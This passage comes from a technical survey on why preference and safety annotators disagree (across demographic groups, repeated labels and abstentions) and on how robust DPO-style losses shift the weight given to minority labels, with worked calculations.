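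Some groups also reacted more strongly to serious harm. Indigenous raters had an estimated 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe when experts had rated it benign, and a 53% chance when experts had rated it extreme. For White raters, the same change in severity raised the chance by only 11 percentage points. Because this difference depends on the item, it could affect preference pairs. But only ten raters identified as Indigenous, and the category combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and other peoples to protect their privacy. With so few raters, estimates for this group can be very imprecise. For example, Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71.

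The results for age are unclear. The paper reports in its results section that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in its discussion that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe". Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant association with age in DICES-350.

DICES is also a weak source on differences between countries, even though its raters lived in the United States and India. Homan and colleagues' models have no term for country. Most of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so an apparent effect of ethnicity could partly be an effect of living there. Country also overlaps with the phase of data collection, which accounted for the biggest differences in the analysis. The last of the three phases had only American raters and a larger share of harmful conversations.

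### Toxicity and emotional awareness in the United States and Germany

Ali and colleagues collected ratings that make groups easier to compare. Their 1,095 participants drew on a common set of 1,761 prompts and responses about gender, whereas PRISM's participants chose the topics. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings in total and about three raters per response.

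The team fitted a mixed-effects model with terms for the participant and the item. Men rated responses 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated responses about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People in their fifties found responses 40.6% less helpful than the youngest adults did. The model also included country, but the paper doesn't list it among the significant effects.

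A model of this type estimates odds, so "18% less toxic" most likely means that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating are 0.82 times a woman's. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. The paper reports a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a 95% interval of very roughly 5% to 30% for the reduction in odds. The difference is probably real but modest. It is an average over all responses, so it doesn't show that men and women would choose different responses from a pair.

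The survey's 85.3% rate of disagreement counts any difference on the five-point scale, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". If three raters had identical views, but each gave the rating they all had in mind only half the time and otherwise landed one point above or below it with equal probability, all three would give the same rating just 16% of the time. They would therefore "disagree" in 84% of cases, so the observed rate could reflect a great deal of sincere disagreement or almost none.

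Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity is more informative. It was 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants. An alpha of 0.38 means that women disagreed with each other 62% as much as they would have if their ratings had been unrelated to the responses. No group's members consistently agreed about toxicity. But these figures measure agreement only within groups. We would also need alpha for mixed pairs, such as one man and one woman, to tell whether people agreed more with their own group than with the other.

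### Topics and favourite models in PRISM

In PRISM, demographic groups differed in what they asked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topics participants chose. About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants, and people from every other region raised abortion less often than Americans. Still, the groups overlapped heavily. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

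People in different places also preferred different chatbots. The team ranked the 21 models by how often each outscored the others when the same participant rated both. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. The United States and the United Kingdom were the only countries with enough participants to analyze separately.

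These changes in rank are hard to interpret. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models varied greatly. The roughly 900 participants outside the two national samples were spread over several regions, so each regional ranking probably relies on little more than 100 people. Zephyr 7B also did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in ordinary ones, so a model could rise in one region because of what people there discussed.

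Another of the team's experiments shows how an average can hide a loss to a smaller group. They chose whichever model a sample of 100 Americans rated highest, then calculated how well it suited different parts of the population. Compared with a representative sample, a sample of only White people gave slightly better results for the American population as a whole but worse results for people who weren't White. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, even though each participant chose among at most four.

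### Variation among people and among models

The largest study of differences in preference is the survey that Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran before building Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four responses. One response leaned towards one end of a value scale, such as traditional values, another leaned towards the opposite end, a third was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary response from Llama-3.3-70B.

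The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 by its position on the scale, left out the ordinary responses, and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, most people were near the middle on both the traditional–secular and the survival–self-expression scale, but a substantial share were in each of the four corners. The 21 language models, answering the same prompts freely in English, were almost all in the secular, self-expression corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

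The survey probably overstates how much people's values vary. Only 70% of the prompts concerned these two scales, so each person's position on a scale is an average of about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three scored responses would have an expected score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so roughly a third of such people would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 despite having no leaning. The models' scores vary less by chance because they are averages over all the relevant prompts. Chance variation in people's scores can't explain why people were centred on "balanced" and the models weren't, since averaging more choices per person would not change that. GPT-4o placed the models' responses on the scales and matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91% of the time, so its errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

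The most useful result for studying minority views is that the five countries are similar. If annotators' preferences are similar on average across countries but vary widely within each one, then knowing that an annotator is Italian or Brazilian doesn't help much in predicting which response they will choose.

### Which concerns lie behind the ratings

Two groups may label the same number of replies unsafe for different reasons. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to infer those reasons from the labels alone. A language model first marks which concepts, such as false claims or a chatbot changing the subject, are present in each DICES-350 conversation. For each rater, an algorithm then looks for a short list of rules that reproduces their labels. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and the predicted label is "unsafe"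 if any rule applies. The researchers call the result an annotator policy model.

In its first test, the method correctly predicted 71 to 83% of the labels from five other language models. The rules it inferred for two artificial annotators, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, reflected that difference.

To compare human groups, they fitted rules to the majority vote within each group. One rule, which appeared for Millennials but not for older raters, applied when someone presented false claims as true and the chatbot was kind and changed the subject. In the conversation that triggered it, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot eventually asked whether they had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennials thought this was unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. Such a rule could matter for preference training because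 it would favour one way of responding to a falsehood over another. Most groups also had rules that identified replies they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

Rules like this are best treated as hypotheses. With only 350 conversations and many possible combinations of concepts, an algorithm can easily find a combination that fits one or two conversations by chance. Using a group's majority vote also hides minorities within the group. And since the rules can only lower a reply's predicted safety, they can't explain the White men's ratings, which would require a reason for accepting a reply that others reject. Oesterling and colleagues also included the 19 raters whom the DICES team had removed. They found that some raters had misread the task and judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's, so part of the disagreement doesn't reflect different values.

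### How much a profile predicts

Several researchers doubt that demographic groups are a useful way to understand disagreement. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, named after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They used 111,780 ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to the toxicity of online comments, and trained a language model to predict how each person would rate comments that weren't in that person's training data. In the basic version, annotators shared most of the network, but each had a separate final layer trained on their own ratings. A second version added a layer for each demographic group. A third had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random.

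Predictions were no more accurate with real demographic groups than with random ones. On an accuracy scale where 100 is perfect, predictions for women scored 62.2 in the basic version, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, with no significant differences. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which used larger models, also reports that training on gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individuals' judgments, while training on each person's own past ratings improved them by a relatively large margin.

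Homan and colleagues' DICES models fit this pattern. A model with terms for only the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings, and adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and phase raised this to 60.4%. Group membership may still influence ratings. If growing up in a certain community makes someone stricter, that strictness is already reflected in their own ratings, so a demographic label adds nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes can still help as a starting point when little else is known about a person.

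The main reply to the sceptics is that a difference can be negligible on average but large on particular items. Of the 48 Black and White raters of the lynching conversation, 25 said "unsafe", so predicting "unsafe" for everyone would be right 52% of the time. Predicting "unsafe" for Black raters and "not unsafe" for White raters would be right 67% of the time. But if only five of the 350 conversations divided people this way, predicting by race would raise average accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Orlikowski and colleagues' scores for men and women varied by about half a point to a point between runs, so they could not have detected a gain that small. They also note that the comments in their data covered toxicity broadly, and they expect group information to help more where the text is about the groups in question.

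A weakness of this reply is that anyone who looks through enough items can find a striking one. The gap of 34 percentage points on the lynching conversation has a 95% interval of about 7 to 60 points. Even if Black and White raters had identical views, a gap that large would probably appear on a handful of 350 conversations. The history of lynching makes this gap more believable, because a researcher could have predicted it before seeing the ratings. For less obvious items, a sound approach is to find gaps using half of the raters and check whether they recur in the other half.

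Both sides can be right, since the sceptics are describing averages over many items and the reply is about a few items. For testing robust losses, the sceptics' evidence is a good reason not to substitute demographic labels for people's own judgments, because one woman's label doesn't represent the view of women as a group. But the reply also matters, because preference training fits a margin to each pair. If a robust loss overrides a group's judgment on five pairs out of 350, an average over the whole dataset would barely change.

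### When a group difference is cultural

A culturally specific view, as defined here, is widely shared within one cultural group and uncommon outside it. A statistically significant gap between groups doesn't establish either condition. On the lynching conversation, 16 of the 23 Black raters said "unsafe", but 45 of the other 81 did too, so the judgment was not specific to Black raters. White raters were the exception, since 64% of them did not call the reply unsafe, compared with 34% of everyone else. But about a third of White raters called it unsafe, so this is still a difference of degree.

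D3 comes closest to a large-scale test of cultural difference, since people in every region judged the same comments. It provides good evidence that region influences what people find offensive, but people in the same region were still far from sharing a view. Alpha was only about 0.14 within North America and within Sub-Saharan Africa, so people in each of these regions disagreed with each other about 86% as much as they would have if their ratings were unrelated to the comments. They disagreed with people from other regions about 89 or 90% as much as under that same baseline. Some comments might still divide the regions sharply, which an average over 4,554 comments would not reveal.

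Researchers also need to rule out other reasons why groups might differ. A translated response can be clumsier than the original, people in one country may use the ends of a rating scale more often, and paid annotators may differ from other people in their country in education or politics. In Ali and colleagues' survey, political views and ethnicity both predicted ratings of emotional awareness, so two national samples with different shares of conservatives could appear to differ because of national culture.

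In the example of Malaysia's independence, most of the 20 annotators who chose 1963 came from Sabah and Sarawak. To call this a culturally specific view, a researcher would also need to know how many annotators from those states chose 1957. If only two did, the view is widely shared there and rare on the peninsula. If 40 did, most annotators from Sabah and Sarawak chose the same year as those from the peninsula, and 1963 is a minority view in those states too.

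## Telling lasting disagreement from random error

Knowing where the 20 annotators who chose 1963 come from doesn't show that they consistently prefer it. An 80/20 split could arise because every annotator chooses 1957 with probability 0.8 each time someone asks, or because 80% always choose 1957 and 20% always choose 1963.

Asking the same annotator twice can distinguish the two pools, but comparing annotators with one another can't. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree when one picks 1957 and the other picks 1963, which happens $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$, or 32%, of the time in both pools. An annotator's own two answers differ 32% of the time in the wavering pool and never in the divided pool. Asking ten annotators a second time would usually be enough to rule out the wavering pool, because the chance that ten wavering annotators all repeat their first answer is $0.68^{10}$, or about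 2%.

Real pools probably mix lasting disagreement with random error. Suppose 87.5% of annotators favour 1957, 12.5% favour 1963, and everyone clicks the response they don't favour 10% of the time. The votes still split 80/20, and one annotator's two answers differ 18% of the time. Of every 100 votes, 20 are for 1963, and about 11 of those are sincere and 9 are errors. A training method that ignored all 20 would therefore discard opinions and errors in roughly equal numbers. This mixture is also harder to detect, since about 80 annotators would have to repeat the question for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from the wavering pool.

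### What repeats and an abstain option reveal

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what each kind of label can establish. In their model, every annotator has a fixed type, which covers anything stable about how they judge. For a given question, let $m$ be the chance that an annotator of a given type prefers response A minus the chance that they prefer B, so $m$ ranges from −1 to 1. The annotator may also have no strict preference, because the responses seem tied or impossible to compare, or because they would rather not answer. In the model, such an annotator flips a fair coin if the interface forces a choice.

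Three numbers then describe the pool. The average preference $\mu$ and the persistent disagreement $\tau$ are the mean and variance of $m$ across annotators. The overall chance that an annotator has no strict preference is $\alpha$.

Anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$, since the share of votes for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. An 80/20 split means $\mu = 0.6$, which is compatible with any $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.4 and any $\tau$ from 0 to $1 - \alpha - \mu^2$. That upper limit is 0.64 when nobody is undecided. Collecting more such labels doesn't narrow these ranges. If two pools have the same $\mu$, any test that tries to tell them apart using only anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

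Here are four pools that all produce an 80/20 split:

| Pool | Two people disagree | One person's two answers differ | Would abstain if allowed | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers 1957 on 80% of occasions and 1963 on 20% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% always prefer 1957, 20% always prefer 1963 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.64 |
| 60% always prefer 1957, 40% never have a preference | 32% | 20% | 40% | 0.24 |
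| Everyone prefers 1957 on 60% of occasions and has no preference on 40% | 32% | 32% | 40% | 0 |

In the last two pools, nobody prefers 1963. All 20 votes for it come from people who had to choose but had no reason to favor either answer. This could realistically happen, since Chua and colleagues' participants often approved of more than one response to the same prompt.

Repeats identify $\tau$ by a short calculation. Code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Two different people disagree with probability $(1 - \mu^2)/2$, and one person's two answers differ with probability $(1 - \mathbb{E}[m^2])/2$. The variance of $m$ is $\mathbb{E}[m^2] - \mu^2$, so

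$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ and $D_{\text{same}}$ are the two disagreement rates. Persistent disagreement is therefore twice the gap between them. An abstain option identifies $\alpha$ directly, as the share of people who use it. Neither addition replaces the other. Repeats alone can't separate the first pool in the table from the last, and an abstain option alone can't separate the first from the second.

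The result depends on assumptions about annotators. If they remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, $D_{\text{same}}$ will be too low and random errors will be mistaken for lasting views. If they sincerely change their minds between the two sessions, it will be too high. A longer delay reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Treating an undecided annotator as a fair coin is also a simplification, because they might habitually click the response on the left. If the interface shuffles the sides each time, this habit behaves like a coin flip, but if the order stays fixed, it produces the same answer twice and looks like a lasting preference for one response.

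Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data. They simulated three kinds of question, on which a developer should remove noise, personalise the model, or ask the user for more information, and gave all three the same pattern of votes. A rule that used only anonymous votes did little better than guessing. Adding either repeats or an abstain option separated some of the cases, but only using both reliably identified all three. The simulated annotators obeyed the theory's assumptions, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show that human annotators behave the same way.

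### Linking a person's labels on different pairs

Repeating questions costs money and tries annotators' patience. Shirali and colleagues show that labels one person gave to different pairs can help serve the same purpose. They want to estimate the variance, across types of user, of the reward difference between two responses, and they prove that no M-estimator can do so consistently from anonymous labels. An M-estimator is any method that fits a model by minimising an average loss over the data, which includes DPO and most other training methods in practical use. A consistent estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

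Their solution uses pairs of labels from the same person. A model learns to predict the chance that one person would prefer a given response in one comparison and also a given response in another. The researcher then asks this model about the same comparison twice. Let $J_1$ be the predicted chance that a person picks A both times, and $J_2$ the chance that they pick A and then B. The sum $J_1 + J_2$ is the overall chance of picking A, so

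$$J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2$$

is the variance, across people, of the chance of picking A. It equals a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' $\tau$ when nobody is undecided. For the divided pool, $J_1$ is 0.8 and $J_2$ is 0, which gives 0.16, or $0.64/4$. Dividing by the squared slope of the sigmoid converts this into an approximate variance of rewards.

In a simulation with three equally common types of user, correcting DPO's loss with this variance moved the model away from a compromise response and towards the responses with the highest average reward.

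If no annotator in a dataset judges the same comparison twice, the model has to extrapolate from how people's answers to different questions correlate. If someone's view on Malaysian independence is unrelated to their other judgments, the model cannot distinguish it from a random error.

Another option is to collect richer answers to a single question. According to Saravanan and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that two-way choices are not enough to recover the different sets of preferences within a population, but that ternary answers or rankings can be. This result assumes that people differ and concerns how to identify their preferences. Repeats and abstentions address the earlier question of whether the disagreement reflects lasting differences at all.

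### Why people disagree

A disagreement that persists when annotation is repeated may still have little to do with values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, such as an ambiguous text; the task, such as unclear instructions; and the annotators, such as their preferences and errors. These sources can interact, because different groups may read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways. For example, annotators from Sabah and from the peninsula may have different federations in mind when they answer the question about Malaysia. Their disagreement would persist and correlate with region, but it might disappear if the prompt said "Malaya".

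For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of them then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
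|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other offers some. The second disagreement is about values in a way the first is not, but annotators might hold to their choices equally firmly in both. A large $\tau$ therefore shows that a disagreement is lasting, but someone still has to read the responses to find out what it is about.

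Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. They have better evidence for the role of preferences than for ruling out annotator error. None of their ten categories of causes covers careless clicks, and "errors" refers to mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The coders looked for a reason people might disagree about a pair, which is easy to find because almost any two responses differ in length or format. Finding one doesn't show that it influenced the annotator's choice, or that the annotator would choose the same way again.

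The team left out pairs on which every annotator reported either a tie or only a slight preference, where random variation is likely to be greatest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated slight preferences less reliably than strong ones. More convincing evidence of real disagreement is that some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. An annotator's mistake could still produce such a conflict, but only if the mistake were large.

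### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Researchers who design robust losses often say that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy, but the sources they cite don't support reading this as a measured rate of mistakes. If it were one, it would be a good reason to distrust uncommon labels.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the figure as a rate of labelling errors and cites only *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *ROPO* defines noise more loosely, to include "incorrect or ambiguous preferences", and says the figure holds for both human and AI annotators. It cites seven works, but they are not independent confirmations, because one is the study by Gao and colleagues, which compiled its table of noise rates from the other six.

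Only one of the ten entries in that table is about human annotators. Five are about AI judges and four about reward models, with rates between 15% and about 41%. Several of these models judged datasets of human preferences, so their "noise" is presumably the rate at which they contradicted the human label. If so, those rates are calculated as if the human label were correct, and they don't measure how often it is wrong.

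The table's one human figure, 19 to 37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the MT-Bench test questions for chatbots. Gao and colleagues describe it as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy, but its two ends match the rates at which Zheng and colleagues' human judges disagreed with one another. Pairs of judges agreed on 81% of comparisons excluding ties and 63% including them. The figure therefore appears to count every disagreement as an error.

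If every disagreement involved an error, about 11% of the judges' labels would be mistakes, not 19%. Two judges disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which equals 0.19 when $e$ is about 0.11. The share of mistakes would be lower if some of the disagreement was sincere. This calculation assumes independent errors, so it would miss mistakes that the judges tended to make together.

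Two judges often disagree on a fifth to a third of comparisons, and nobody in this chain of citations has established how much of this disagreement is error. This matters in practice because Liang and colleagues recommend discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest training loss. They found that removing 20 or 30% worked best, and they attribute this to a usual noise rate of 20 to 30%, for which they cite Gao and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues list annotator disagreement as a source of noise, alongside ambiguity and labelling errors.

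Both teams also assume, as Chowdhury and colleagues do, that every pair has a single correct answer. Zhu and colleagues add a version in which flips are more common when the two responses are close in quality. This models accidental errors more realistically, but it still does not account for annotators who sincerely hold a minority view.

### What PRISM and DICES can establish

DICES-350 provides one of the two quantities that the formula for $\tau$ requires. Because 104 people rated every reply, it gives a good estimate of how often two people disagree about that reply. It can't show how often one person would rate the same reply differently a second time, because nobody rated a reply twice. Considered alone, the disagreement about any one reply could therefore come entirely from raters' own inconsistency, entirely from lasting differences between them, or from any mix of the two.

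With rater identifiers, researchers can do better by checking whether the same people object to several replies. Suppose that 20 out of 100 raters call one reply unsafe and 20 call another unsafe. If the raters were only wavering, about four people would be in both groups. If 10 people are in both, the covariance between the two sets of labels, coded as +1 and −1, is $4 \times (0.10 - 0.04)$, or 0.24. The square of this covariance can't exceed the product of the two replies' $\tau$ values, and neither $\tau$ can exceed 0.64, so each must be at least $0.24^2 / 0.64$, or 0.09. If the same 20 people called both replies unsafe, both $\tau$ values would have to be 0.64.

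DICES can therefore give a lower bound on persistent disagreement, but not an exact measurement. The bound will often be low, though predicting each label from a rater's answers to many other replies could raise it. It also includes disagreement that doesn't reflect opinions about the reply. For example, some raters may consistently answer "safe" without reading, or misunderstand the task in the same way every time. A rater's general strictness also raises the bound, although it would cancel out if the same rater compared two replies.

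The "Unsure" option in DICES gives some information about $\alpha$, since raters could choose it when they couldn't decide whether a reply was harmful. But it applies to safety questions about a single reply. A rater who confidently calls two replies safe may still have no preference between them, and a researcher who turns these ratings into preference pairs must decide how to handle such ties.

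PRISM provides less information about each comparison. Usually only one person scored each set of responses, and only once, so a researcher can calculate neither disagreement rate. Nearly equal scores may reflect either a tie or a weak but lasting preference.

PRISM does have many linked judgments from each person, and scores that rank up to four responses at a time. Shirali et al. and Chidambaram et al. find these kinds of data useful. The data could support a statistical model of how participants' preferences vary, for example in how much they like long answers or refusals. Such a model could estimate how likely someone is to stand by an unusual choice, but the estimate would depend on their choices about other prompts and on the model's assumptions about how those choices are related.

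## What robust preference losses do to a minority's labels

Developers usually don't know how much of an 80/20 split in their preference labels is error, so every robust loss depends on an assumption about it. The simplest way to see the effect of that assumption is to consider a single pair that the model can fit freely, meaning that learning from other pairs doesn't affect its margin and training continues until the loss stops falling.

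Let $q$ be the share of labels for the less popular response, and $m$ the model's margin for the more popular response over it. The fitted minority probability, $\sigma(-m)$, is the model's estimate of the chance that an annotator prefers the less popular response. The values below are calculated from the published loss functions, not taken from the results of the papers that introduced them, and a real training run may stop well short of these values.

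### One pair, fitted freely

Ordinary DPO fits $q$ exactly because the two groups of labels balance each other. Each label pulls on the margin with a strength equal to the slope of its loss, which for DPO is one minus the probability that the model currently gives to that label. At a margin of 1.39, each of the 80 labels for 1957 pulls with a strength of 0.2 and each of the 20 labels for 1963 with a strength of 0.8, so each side's total is 16. The 20 labels can keep the margin from rising further only because, under DPO, labels pull hardest when the model contradicts them, and most robust losses weaken this pull.

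Conservative DPO, or cDPO, is an exception. Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that practitioners use. It counts each label as $1-e$ of a vote for the chosen response and $e$ of a vote for the rejected one, a technique called label smoothing. The fitted minority probability becomes

$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $e = 0.1$, this is $0.18 + 0.08$, or 0.26. Smoothing moves every fit towards an even split, so it gives a minority more than its share.

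Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, rDPO, moves the fit the other way. The developer assumes that chance flips a share $e$ of the labels, and the loss subtracts the effect that such flips would have on average. Writing $\ell(m)$ for the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, the loss for one label is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

where $m$ is the margin in the direction of that label. Averaged over all the labels on the pair, the weight on the majority's side is $(1-q-e)/(1-2e)$ and the weight on the minority's side is

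$$\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

The two weights add up to 1, so the second is the fitted minority probability as long as it isn't negative. For $q = 0.2$, it is 0.125 if the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.1, and zero if the developer assumes 0.2. When $q$ equals $e$, the minority's labels have no weight and the margin grows without limit, as it does after majority voting. If $q$ is below $e$, the minority's weight is negative, and training can lower the loss without limit by contradicting the minority's labels more strongly. If a developer used the bottom of the often-quoted 20–40% range as the flip rate, training would push the fitted probability of any minority of 20% or less toward zero.

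Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), doesn't need an assumed flip rate. It replaces the average loss with

$$-b \,\log\,\text{mean}\big[\sigma(\text{margin})^{1/b}\big]$$

where each margin is again in the direction of its label and $b$ is a constant that the developer chooses. A label that the model strongly contradicts adds almost nothing to this mean, so it has less influence than under DPO. For a single pair, minimising the loss amounts to maximising $(1-q)s^{1/b} + q(1-s)^{1/b}$, where $s = \sigma(m)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for $b$ above 1,

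$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{b/(b-1)}$$

so the odds of majority to minority are raised to the power $b/(b-1)$. With $b = 2$, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the minority gets 1/17, or about 0.06. Very large values of $b$ bring back ordinary DPO. At $b = 1$ or below, the majority gets everything.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose SymPO, which uses losses for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is always the same number $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(m) = \sigma(-m)$. The average over the pair's labels is then

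$$(1-q)\,\ell(m) + q\,\big(K - \ell(m)\big) = qK + (1-2q)\,\ell(m)$$

The minority's labels only multiply the majority's loss by $1-2q$ and add a constant. This slows training, to 60% of its full speed when $q = 0.2$, but doesn't change the end result. With the sigmoid loss, the margin grows without limit and the trained model gives no weight to the minority's preference, whether the minority made up 5% of the annotators or 45%.

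The ramp loss, the other symmetric loss that Nishimori and colleagues tested on language models, can give a different result. It falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is flat after that, so a model that starts at a margin of zero gets no gradient beyond that point. A margin of 1 corresponds to a minority probability of 0.27, compared with 0.20 under DPO.

The loss in ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds $a$ times the sigmoid loss to DPO's. Their reason for keeping some of DPO's loss is that its softer fit "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities". In a free fit, the minority probability $p$ satisfies

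$$p + a(1-2q)\,p(1-p) = q$$

Their main experiments use $a = 14$. With $q = 0.2$, this makes $p$ about 0.022, so the DPO part protects very little of the minority's share. They also tried $a = 6$ and $a = 30$, for which $p$ is 0.045 and 0.011. They report that smaller values of $a$ worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summarisation, which they consider the more objective task.

The last variant, DPO-PRO from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, also favours the minority. It starts from an estimate of how many annotators prefer each response and trains against the least favourable split within a certain distance of that estimate. If the model already prefers 1957, that split has more votes for 1963. The method therefore replaces $q$ with $q + \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$, capped at 0.5, where $\rho$ sets the distance. With $\rho = 0.1$, it raises a 20% minority to 33% and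 any minority above about 35% to 50%. The estimate has to come from several votes or from a model's scores. On pairs with only one yes-or-no label, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO unless the developer also smooths the labels.

The table lists the results for minorities of 20% and 40%.

| Loss | Setting | Fitted minority probability, $q = 0.20$ | Fitted minority probability, $q = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
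| DPO-PRO | $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Conservative DPO | $e = 0.1$ | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary DPO | – | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| rDPO | $e = 0.1$ | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| rDPO | $e = 0.2$ | 0 | 0.33 |
| Dr. DPO | $b = 2$ | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| ROPO, loss only | $a = 14$ | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid loss (SymPO) | – | 0 | 0 |

Losses called "robust" can therefore have opposite effects. Conservative DPO and DPO-PRO guard against overconfidence, so they make the model less confident in the majority's choice. The losses below ordinary DPO in the table make the model more confident in that choice because they guard against wrong labels.

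### When the corrections are right

If all 100 annotators prefer 1957 and the 20 votes for 1963 are slips, the correct minority probability is zero. The sigmoid loss and rDPO with $e = 0.2$ both reach zero, and Dr. DPO gets closer to it than DPO does. Every correction below DPO in the table is therefore an improvement if the minority's labels are flips.

rDPO can even get the amount right. Liang and colleagues prove that if chance flips a share $e$ of all labels, DPO's fit moves towards an even split by exactly the formula given above for conservative DPO. rDPO applies the inverse of that formula. In the earlier mixed pool, where sincere support for 1963 is 12.5% and a 10% rate of misclicks raises its share of the votes to 20%, rDPO with $e = 0.1$ recovers the 12.5%. It would also return 12.5% for a pool in which all 20 votes for 1963 were sincere, and there it would cost the minority more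 than a third of its support.

This defence doesn't apply to conservative DPO, which moves the fit further from the truth when labels have been flipped. Liang and colleagues show that it tolerates noise only at $e = 0.5$, where every label counts equally for both responses, so the model can learn nothing from the labels.

The sigmoid loss tolerates noise for a different reason from rDPO. According to another of Liang and colleagues' theorems, its optimum gives a response a probability of 1 if more than half of the true preferences favour it, and 0 otherwise. Random flips don't affect this result because it doesn't depend on the size of the majority. Even if annotators make no mistakes and sincerely split 60/40, the sigmoid loss gives the majority's preferred response a probability of 1 and the minority's 0.

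A robust loss can be worth using when there is a known correct answer. Nishimori and colleagues took pairs of handwritten digits with labels that tended to favour the larger digit, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained reward models on the result. Models trained with the logistic loss that DPO uses picked the larger digit in 58.3% of new pairs, compared with 68.8% for the sigmoid loss and 70.8% for the ramp loss. But the labels that favour the smaller digit in such a dataset don't reflect anyone's sincere preference.

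The other part of the defence is that none of these losses changes which response comes first. Like DPO, they all rank 1957 above 1963 in the 80/20 case. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a trained model's rewards put responses in the right order, its answers will have a higher true reward on average than the model's answers before training. The lost information about the size of the majority may not matter to a developer who only needs the better of two responses.

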